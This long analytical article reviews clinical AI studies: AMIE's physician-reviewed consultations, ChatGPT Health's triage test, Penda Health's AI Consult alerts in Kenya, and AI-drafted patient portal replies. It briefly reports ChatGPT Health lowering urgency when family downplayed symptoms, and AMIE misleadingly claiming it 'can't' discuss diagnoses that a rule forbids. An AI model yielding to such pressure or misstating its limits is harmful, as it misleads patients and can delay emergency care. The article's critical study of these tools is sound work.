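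Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took about 40 percent less physician time than a full typed consultation did in an earlier AMIE study. A clinic might not save that much, because most of its consultations are spoken. AMIE's long notes took slightly longer to review than the clinicians' notes. Seven reviewers interviewed afterwards described the editing as mentally demanding, partly because the same text had to serve the patient, other clinicians and billing.

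Reviewers' edits improved the diagnoses in 6.7 percent of AMIE's cases and made them worse in 21.7 percent. The independent physicians thought reviewers had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3 percent of cases. These results give some support to the worry in the *JAMA* article that clinicians can make a good system's output worse. But scores for diagnostic quality don't measure all the value of review. The most useful edit in Zhang's case was probably the advice about when to go to hospital, which didn't affect whether the diagnosis was right.

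### One hundred patients in Boston

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. The clinicians due to see them received the transcript and a summary.

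AMIE had more freedom in this study than in the 2025 study. It tentatively told patients about possible diagnoses to discuss with their clinician and, if patients asked, could suggest next steps to raise at the appointment. It also produced a full management plan, but only for the researchers.

A physician reviews guardrailed AMIE's advice before the patient sees it. In Boston, a physician instead watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if someone was at risk of harm, the AI was causing serious distress, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked. The physician then talked with the patient straight away and corrected any errors. A patient who asked about cancer could therefore get an answer from AMIE with a doctor on hand to correct it. But this occupies a physician for the whole chat as well as the appointment, so it doesn't save physicians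 time as delayed review is meant to. The Boston study also can't show how guardrailed AMIE would work with real patients.

The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats, but they made remarks to patients in three. One checked for a possible emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent, which would be more than 40 of the 1,452 urgent care visits the clinic scheduled during the study. The patients were also relatively low-risk, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the researchers had excluded people who were known to be pregnant or had mental health complaints. Nobody in the study needed emergency care, so the study couldn't show how AMIE would handle a patient who might be bleeding internally.

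Eight weeks after the appointments, a panel worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments (90 percent). It was in the top three for 75 percent and ranked first for 56 percent. For 52 patients, however, the final diagnosis rested on clinicians' judgement without a confirming test. Some of those clinicians had probably read AMIE's list, so part of the agreement could be due to AMIE's influence.

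Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans as similar in quality and safety to those of the patients' clinicians, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine patients and read their records.

The weakness in planning matters because Google's researchers have also tested AMIE on managing disease over several visits, in work that *Nature* published in June 2026. Brodeur and colleagues say that in simulations, including some of this kind of care, AMIE performed comparably to primary care physicians and in some respects better. A plan might score well in a scripted case even if it would be too expensive or too hard to arrange in a real clinic.

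Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and were still better after they had seen their clinician. Yet fewer than half thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or found it honest and trustworthy. Most of the others were neutral. Patients rated its empathy lower than the physicians who read the transcripts did.

Clinicians who had read AMIE's output found it helpful in 75 percent of cases. But every participant used AMIE, so the study can't show whether it improved or shortened the appointments, or whether an ordinary questionnaire would have done as well. Patients' attitudes might have improved partly because a doctor was watching, and people who volunteer to chat with an AI for $25 or $50 may be easier to please than others. The researchers also switched to a faster Gemini model after 50 chats, so the results combine two versions of the system.

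### What an unanswered question costs the patient

Neither study measured what it is like for a sick person to ask whether she has cancer and get no answer. The actors in the 2025 study weren't ill, and the researchers had told them not to expect a diagnosis, so their high ratings for empathy are weak evidence of how a frightened patient would react. In the Boston study, AMIE was allowed to discuss possible diagnoses.

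A real patient in Zhang's position would leave the chat knowing that her symptom might be significant and that AMIE wouldn't discuss cancer. She could easily take the refusal to mean that she has cancer. A doctor who couldn't yet rule out cancer would usually tell her that an ulcer is more likely, that an endoscopy should settle the question, and when she'll have the result. AMIE's own list of possible diagnoses would have supported telling her that an ulcer is more likely. Its statement that it "can't" discuss possibilities is also a little misleading, since it is able to but a rule forbids it. It would be more honest, and probably less frightening, to tell her that only a doctor may answer this question and when she will hear from one.

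There is still a good case for withholding AMIE's answer for a while, because its first choice of diagnosis was wrong in nearly one in five scenarios. A patient wrongly told she probably has cancer could spend days in fear, and one wrongly told she has an ulcer might skip the endoscopy. Physician review also makes someone accountable for the advice she gets.

These reasons justify a short wait, but guardrailed AMIE has no deadline for the review. The telehealth platform Alan requires a physician to rate each reply from its chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. A strict deadline would make the service depend on having a physician free, which Vedadi and colleagues wanted to avoid. A clinic could compromise by promising same-day replies, and much faster ones for worrying symptoms.

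For emergencies, even a same-day reply may be too slow. At the end of its chat with a patient who might have been bleeding internally, AMIE told her to wait for an email, so she would learn when to go to hospital only after a physician had reviewed the case. Because the rule counts tailored referrals as advice, AMIE arguably couldn't have sent her to hospital itself. The rule needs an exception so that certain symptoms trigger immediate escalation to a clinician and a fixed warning, identical for everyone who reports them. The reviewing physicians also wanted more ways to respond, such as phoning the patient or calling an ambulance.

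The rule also does only so much for humanistic care, because it requires a physician to decide what to tell the patient but not to speak with her. A patient may first learn that she could have cancer from an email drafted by software and approved by a doctor she has never met. The physician can request a consultation instead, but the design offers this mainly for cases where AMIE's findings aren't well enough supported, not for bad news. A clinic could require a phone call or appointment whenever a message raises the possibility of a life-threatening disease.

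### ChatGPT Health and the absence of a clinician

OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, a consumer product launched in January 2026, answers patients immediately, without a clinician reviewing the answer first. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it judges the urgency of a problem. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each one under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. Three physicians independently set the correct level of urgency for each case, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

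ChatGPT Health did well with cases of intermediate urgency but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, or with impending respiratory failure to get checked within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. It also overestimated the urgency of 65 percent of non-urgent cases. In the paper's peer review file, one reviewer suggested that this tendency to rate cases as intermediate probably reflects the model's training data.

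Recommendations in borderline cases were also much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms. The odds ratio was 11.7, though with a wide confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. Messages directing suicidal users to crisis services appeared unpredictably, and more often when the user had described no specific method than when they had. They should appear more often when a user describes a specific method, since that usually suggests greater danger.

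The 52 percent figure comes from cases written for the test, so it does not mean that the product fails half of all users with emergencies. Each case appeared 16 times, so a single badly handled emergency could account for as many as 16 errors. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test will be real-world triage, which he thinks human clinicians currently do better.

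Other systems have done better, though on different tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 4 out of 50 high-risk breathing problems, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that mistakes by OpenEvidence, a tool made for physicians, tended towards caution.

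Better models would make fewer dangerous errors, but with a consumer product the user is still the only person who can notice one. Brodeur and colleagues cite research showing that patients can't reliably do this. A patient with ketoacidosis who is told she can wait two days has little reason to doubt it, especially if her family agrees.

Guardrailed AMIE wouldn't be allowed to give her that advice, and a physician who read her case within the hour could send her to hospital. But if the physician didn't read it until the next day, she might lose about as much time as she would by following ChatGPT Health's advice. A trial of guardrailed AMIE with real patients should therefore measure how long the most urgent cases wait for review, as well as how often the system follows its rule.

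## AI Consult in Kenya and the second check on a clinician's decision

Guardrailed AMIE interviews the patient, and a physician then checks its work. AI Consult, a tool used in Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, reverses that order. The clinician sees the patient and writes down decisions, which a large language model then checks for mistakes. The patient never sees the software, and the clinician can overrule it.

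Penda is a social enterprise whose 16 clinics provide primary and urgent care around the clock. As in much of Kenya, patients mostly see *clinical officers*, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but aren't doctors. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to call on.

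### How the alerts work

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the design. The officer types into the electronic record as usual. Each time she leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines), the system sends what she has written so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's instructions include Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own procedures. A result comes back in under three seconds on average, in one of three colours:

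- *Green* is a tick, meaning the model found no concerns.
- *Yellow* is a ringing bell for a moderate concern. The officer can open it or ignore it.
- *Red* is a pop-up for a possible safety-critical error. She must view and acknowledge it before she can continue.

The clinical officer is required to look at a red alert, but she doesn't have to change anything. AI Consult can't order tests or prescribe drugs, so keeping it in a supporting role doesn't depend on staff following a policy.

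Penda arrived at this timing by trial and error. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60 percent of visits. They also often ignored correct advice. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by that point the officer had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

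Penda also adjusted the threshold for red alerts to keep the pop-ups from becoming too frequent. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, but relaxed them for gaps in the patient's history, because acting on every such alert would have required its officers to take far longer histories than they normally do.

### One child's visit

A mother brings in a two-and-a-half-year-old child who has vomited four times. The officer examines the child, orders a blood count and a rapid test for strep throat, and enters a diagnosis of acute bacterial tonsillitis. The blood count shows low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells, which together indicate anaemia, but the officer doesn't include it in the diagnosis.

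When the officer leaves the diagnosis field, a red alert appears. It points to the two blood results and recommends looking for a cause such as iron deficiency. The officer adds iron deficiency anaemia to the record, so that someone can treat it.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) presents this visit as an example of the tool working well, and it did work well for the anaemia. But the strep test was negative, and strep is the usual bacterial cause of tonsillitis. The published alert doesn't flag the diagnosis of bacterial tonsillitis, which stayed in the final record. An officer who has just dealt with a red alert could easily assume that the tool has checked the rest of her note and found no problems.

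### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. (The group sizes in their paper, 20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without, add up to only 39,579. OpenAI gives the first group as 20,859, which produces the larger total, so someone probably swapped two digits in that group's size.)

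To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the last seven weeks, which the researchers had chosen as the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 24.2 percent) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (6.8 to 18.3 percent) than those without it. They also made 32 percent fewer errors in history-taking (21.9 to 40.5 percent) and 10 percent fewer in choosing tests (1.0 to 18.8 percent).

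Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. Combined with the percentages above, this implies that about 35 percent of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error and 57 percent a treatment error. AI Consult therefore left most errors in place, with the shares still at about 29 and 49 percent when clinicians had the tool.

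The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two rated the same visit, kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.22 to 0.29. This disagreement mostly adds noise and doesn't favour either group. A more serious problem is that the physicians judged only the written record. By the end of the study, officers with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. That probably explains part of the improvement in history-taking. Fuller notes are less likely to explain an improvement when an officer removes a wrong drug, as one did after an alert about an unnecessary antibiotic for a toddler with diarrhoea.

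OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and employed several of the researchers.

### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3 percent lower in the group that had the tool, with a confidence interval from 11.1 percent lower to 3.0 percent higher. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in any category was still red. It could calculate this for both groups because the software also ran silently for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. At first the rate was 35 to 40 percent in both groups, so seeing the alerts made almost no difference to it.

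This was partly because responses were slow and alerts didn't always appear. Penda fixed these faults and started a campaign to get officers to use the tool. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained its strengths and limits and offered coaching. Managers showed each officer her left-in-red rate and how she ranked against her peers, much as Pennsylvania's cancer clinics did with conversations about dying. The rate fell to 20 percent among officers with the tool and stayed near 40 percent among the others. A clinic that bought the software without the coaching might get results closer to those of the first month.

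The campaign also gave officers a reason to comply with alerts they thought were wrong, because managers tracked the alerts they left unresolved. Some alerts were wrong. One officer complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. When the final check on treatment was red, the physicians found an error in 68 percent of cases and considered the treatment acceptable in the rest. When it was green, they still found an error in 34 percent.

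Penda used praise and coaching, which are much milder than the discipline alleged in the UnitedHealth lawsuit. But its measure does not distinguish a justified refusal from a missed warning. Penda could correct for this by having a physician review a sample of each officer's unresolved alerts before ranking the officers.

### The 2026 randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did better when their clinicians had AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned clinical officers rather than individual patients (a cluster-randomised design), because an officer who used the tool for one patient could still apply what she had learned when seeing the next without it. Of the 103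 officers, 52 had AI Consult and 51 didn't.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a life-threatening event. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which officers had the tool.

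Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The adjustment reverses the direction of the result because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients, and at another they saw 90 of 675. Michigan Public reports the adjusted fall in odds as a "23% decrease in treatment failures", although the raw number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

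In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common with AI Consult.

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Higher rating for diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Higher rating for treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Higher rating for completeness of the note | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
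| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |

The three ratings come from the panel's review of 2,000 visits and are the best evidence that the tool improved decisions. But the panel was reading notes, as in 2025, and in the trial officers could copy parts of the model's suggestions into them, so some of the improvement may reflect the model's wording rather than the officer's thinking. The researchers found little change in the specific practices they measured. Officers gave antibiotics to 76 percent of patients with fever when they had the tool and 79 percent when they didn't. These subgroups were small, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement.

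Antibiotic costs fell by 15 cents per patient (4 to 25 cents), more than the 4 cents per patient it cost to run the model.

Patients didn't know which group they were in and were equally satisfied in both. The typical consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool. This suggests that a check can run in the background without intruding on the conversation, though it doesn't settle whether patients should know about it. Researchers told patients in the trial's consent form that AI would assist the clinician. In routine care, Penda would need another way to tell patients so that they could object.

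### What officers did with the red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8 percent of cases, neutral in 4.0 percent, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2 percent.

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered their response clinically justified in 28.4 percent. Officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so many of the 716 unjustified responses must have been partial ones, in which an officer fixed one problem and left another.

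Review in name only was a problem at Penda, but a bigger one was that officers acknowledged good warnings and then did too little about them. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, so it tested the tool as officers chose to use it.

### How better decisions can leave outcomes unchanged

The researchers designed the trial to detect a drop in treatment failures by half, from 2 percent to 1 percent. That was optimistic for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13 percent. Most patients at a clinic like Penda's get better whatever the officer decides. About 60 percent of those in the trial had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up on their own.

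If 20 of every 1,000 patients have a treatment failure and a clinician's error causes half of those failures, a tool that prevents 13 percent of the errors would prevent about 1.3 failures per 1,000 patients. A trial would need several hundred thousand patients to detect that reliably. Detecting even a fall from 2 percent to 1.5 percent would take more than four times as many patients as this trial enrolled. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations showing that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a difference in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

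Follow-up was also too short to capture some of the expected benefits. The child with anaemia would probably not have come to obvious harm within two weeks, even without the diagnosis. Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She would have diagnosed a cold and sent him home, but a yellow alert about his raised heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery. If she had missed it, the boy might well have recovered from his cold and counted as a treatment success.

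Patients' own reports can even be misleading. In the 2025 study, 7.9 percent of patients whom physicians judged to have received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere afterwards, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that the first group felt their need for medicine had been met. An officer who rightly refuses an antibiotic may therefore appear to have given worse care.

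The comparison group may also have been unusually good, because Penda already ran regular audits and peer review. The trial began four days after the rollout study ended, with a new random assignment, so some officers without the tool had presumably been using it the week before. If they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would shrink.

None of this shows that the tool helped patients. The trial's confidence interval runs from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A small benefit and no benefit are both plausible, but a halving of failures falls just outside the interval, as does a substantial increase. The researchers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but with so few events they could easily have missed a rare harm. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*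 (2026), from a research centre involved in the trial, reports the better decisions in its headline and the unchanged outcomes in the text.

### Do clinicians and software do better together?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. They found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that a clinician with AI rarely does better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that clinicians with AI in these studies did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams beat both.

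Newer analyses show the same pattern. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) re-examines two studies covering six clinical settings and 8,723 judgements. In every setting, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis that isn't limited to medicine, finds that people with AI perform 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two is better alone (0.18 to 0.52).

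Medical Economics describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which adding AI helped when people were already better than the software, but adding a person made results worse when the software was better. One reason is that people discard good advice. In the randomised experiment reported in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians left out many of the AI's appropriate recommendations. Had they added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the AI did, because the two made different mistakes. Some teams do succeed. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study in which the combined diagnoses of a clinician and one language model were more accurate than those of either alone.

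These results support the *JAMA* forecast that AI alone will outperform physicians working with it, but they don't apply well to Penda. Neither Penda study tested the model without an officer, and it's hard to see how one could have, because AI Consult works from what an officer has seen, heard and typed. In most experiments, someone has already collected the findings and written them into the case. When the model flagged a number for the boy with the murmur, Njeri still had to know what to listen for.

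The evidence suggests that officers should defer to red alerts more often than they do. But applying the advice automatically would be a mistake as long as about 4 percent of it is unsafe or inappropriate. When an officer leaves a red alert unresolved, Penda could instead escalate it to a senior clinician, who could phone the officer while the patient is still in the building. An officer with a good reason for disagreeing could explain it on the call.

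### Does deciding first protect skill?

A second check is only useful if the clinician can still judge it. The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skill when they rely on AI comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the live image. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in a multicentre study that Agweyu and colleagues cite, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors had got used to working with it. The doctors found precancerous growths less often afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. It also concerned a visual skill, which may fade differently from the skill of working out a diagnosis.

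Having the clinician decide first should help, because she still practises the skill. At Penda, officers with the tool seem to have improved. The share of their visits with a red first check in at least one category fell from 45 to 35 percent during the rollout, while it stayed at 45 to 50 percent among officers who couldn't see the alerts. Because the first check comes before any feedback on that field, Korom and colleagues interpret the fall as learning.

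This evidence is encouraging but incomplete. The model that gave the officers feedback also graded them, so they may partly have learned to write notes that it rates highly. The officers with alerts kept them throughout the eleven-week study, so the study doesn't show how they would do without them. They also had some help with their decisions, since an officer gets feedback on her history before she enters a diagnosis and on the diagnosis before she prescribes. Over time, she might also take less care because she expects the software to catch her mistakes.

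Clinicians may also be somewhat less accurate if they decide before seeing the AI's output. Liu and colleagues found greater benefit when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time. The randomised trial in *From Tool to Teammate* used written cases to compare having the AI or the physician give an opinion first. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that physicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 85 percent when the AI went first, and 82 percent when they did. The AI alone scored 87 percent. The three-point difference is small, and might be worth accepting if deciding first keeps clinicians able to work alone. But the trial did not test what they could do months later.

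Penda could test this because it can already run AI Consult without showing clinicians the alerts. It could hide them from experienced users on randomly chosen low-risk visits and have physicians compare those users' decisions with those of officers who have never had the tool. The hidden alerts could still go to a supervisor, so that no patient would lose the protection of a red alert.

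## AI-drafted replies to patients and how well clinicians review them

AI Consult checks a decision the clinician has already made. Software that drafts replies to patients' messages writes first, and the clinician's reading is the only check. Patients send these messages through a portal, a secure website or app linked to their medical record, to ask about symptoms, test results or medicines. Primary care physicians receive almost 50 a day, according to Biro and Ratwani's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*.

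*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes the workflow at a university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands. One language model classified each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. A second model, GPT-4, then drafted a reply using the message, instructions for that category, and details from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies and medicines. The clinician saw the message and the draft together and chose to start from the draft or from a blank page. She had to open the draft before sending it, but could then send it unchanged.

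In one exchange, a patient recovering from norovirus seems to have asked when to send in a stool sample. The AI draft advised waiting until three weeks had passed. The clinician's reply said four weeks, explained what would happen if the result was high, and wished the patient a quick recovery. AI's supporting role is meant to work this way, and it depends on clinicians reading drafts this carefully.

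### Four drafts with errors

Biro, Ratwani and colleagues tested that reading in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft, and asked them to edit the drafts as needed. Four drafts contained errors:

- a typing error in the name of a medicine;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that understated the urgency of a possible blood clot;
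- a reply that treated a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

The physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one caught all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65 percent missed each error and that 35 to 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only five of the 20 noticed the problem in the ketoacidosis reply. Since at most nine sent that reply unedited, at least six must have edited it and left the dangerous part in. An edit is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the content. Afterwards, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use.

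The sample was small and the patients were invented. Every message came with a draft, so the study can't show how many of these problems the physicians would have missed if they had written the replies themselves. The miss rate could be higher in practice, because faulty drafts are probably less common than the study's four in 18, and people tend to watch a system less closely the more reliable it seems.

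Other experiments support the finding that people follow wrong suggestions even when they know enough to reject them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced ones. Showing the software's reasoning can even increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

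Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one draft described a splint that nobody had applied, and all but the least experienced of six physicians removed it. The splint was probably easier to catch partly because it was on the page, whereas the physician reviewing the ketoacidosis reply had to think of what was missing. Errors on the page can still get through, though, and most of Biro's physicians missed a misspelt medicine.

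### When the draft supplies the judgment

The Groningen hospital describes its tool as a way to reduce administrative work, not as decision support, and says European medical device rules therefore don't apply to it. That description is accurate only if clinicians form their own view and use the draft for wording.

In *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists in Boston answered simulated messages from cancer patients, first by themselves and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. They judged that sending the draft unedited would risk severe harm in 7.1 percent of their ratings and death in 0.6 percent, usually because the draft was wrong about how urgent the problem was.

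The edited replies were also much closer to the drafts than to what the oncologists had written unaided. The average reply grew from 34 words to 160, with more education and self-care advice but fewer direct instructions, such as telling the patient to come in. Agreement between oncologists on clinical content rose from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.52. Agreement of 0.10 is poor, so some convergence could be an improvement. But the rise suggests that the oncologists were adopting the model's assessment as well as its phrasing, and Chen and colleagues ask whether the model is still supporting decisions or has started making them.

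In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered common questions about cataract surgery. When they could edit an AI draft directly, they changed only 34 of 144. One surgeon tells his own patients to wait two weeks before washing their heads, but he left in a draft's advice to wait one week because the draft was "not completely wrong".

Yet other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch. They rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of those produced by directly editing a draft. Anyone considering a ban on drafting because reviewers miss errors should also consider the errors that busy clinicians make without it.

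The surgeons also worked faster with the drafts, averaging 28 seconds per answer instead of 52. Editing a draft took them 50 seconds, about as long as writing from scratch, so almost all the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged. The averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each of those.

### Drafts in daily use

In live use, clinicians make little use of AI drafts. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a ten-month study of more than 55,000 messages at NYU Langone Health in New York, where staff started from the draft 19.4 percent of the time. At Groningen, staff started from the draft for 58 percent of 919 replies but often deleted nearly all of it, and only about a quarter of the replies sent kept a meaningful amount of the draft's text. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting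 responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including a live trial in which clinicians used 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no editing.

These figures are somewhat reassuring, because clinicians who discard most drafts are not approving everything they see. But the figures measure how much text clinicians kept, not how many errors they sent.

Time savings have been small. The median reply at NYU took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. At Groningen the difference was four seconds, because clinicians who used drafts wrote faster but spent longer reading. NYU's system also drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that got no reply, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). In one live study in Hu's review, clinicians' scores for workload and exhaustion fell even though reply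 times didn't change.

### How many errors reach patients?

The number of serious errors that reach patients is *N* × *s* × *m*, where *N* is the number of replies clinicians send based on drafts, *s* is the share of those drafts that contain a serious error, and *m* is the share of those errors that clinicians miss in review.

Suppose a health system sends 10,000 replies a month and a fifth of them start from an AI draft, as at NYU. If 2 percent of those 2,000 drafts contain a serious error and clinicians miss two-thirds of the errors, as in Biro's simulation, about 27 of the 40 serious errors would reach patients each month. The figure would be about seven with a serious-error rate of 0.5 percent, and about 103 with the 7.7 percent rate from the 2023 ratings in Boston.

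Nobody has a good estimate of *s* for current systems. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), physicians found errors in 57 of 100 real drafts at Stanford. But the researchers had deliberately included many drafts that software had already flagged, and they counted faults of tone and clarity as well as clinical mistakes. Newer models probably do better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (October 2026) compared three drafting systems on 51 messages and still found occasional concerns about clinical recommendations. Clinicians also choose which drafts to use, and presumably reject some of the worst.

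By this calculation, review removes only a third of the errors. If clinicians already miss two-thirds, complacency can raise their miss rate by at most half, to 100 percent. A model that made half as many serious errors would therefore send fewer of them to patients even if nobody read its drafts. This is a strong reason to improve the drafts but not to stop reviewing them, since the errors clinicians catch may include emergencies and someone has to be responsible for the advice.

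### California's disclosure law

The California Legislature's *AB 3030*, in force since 1 January 2025, requires health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices to tell patients when generative AI has produced a message about their clinical information. Letters, emails and similar messages must carry this disclaimer prominently at the beginning. The message must also explain how to reach a human provider. Physicians who don't comply face discipline against their licences, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*.

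BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare* explains that neither duty applies if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The likely reasoning is that a clinician who reviews a message adopts it as her own, as she would a letter typed by a secretary. The exemption also gives hospitals a reason to have someone read each draft. It requires that a clinician actually reviewed the message, whereas the FDA's test for decision support requires only that she be able to review the recommendation. AB 3030's standard is therefore stricter on paper, but compliance is much harder to verify.

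If clinicians barely review the drafts, the exemption leaves patients worse informed than they would be without it. A mother whose child has ketoacidosis could receive the stomach-bug reply with no label and no instructions for reaching a person, because a physician had glanced at it. If the system had sent the same text automatically, she would have received both. A law-firm commentary on LexBlog warns against letting review become a "rubber stamp" and notes the concern that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security.

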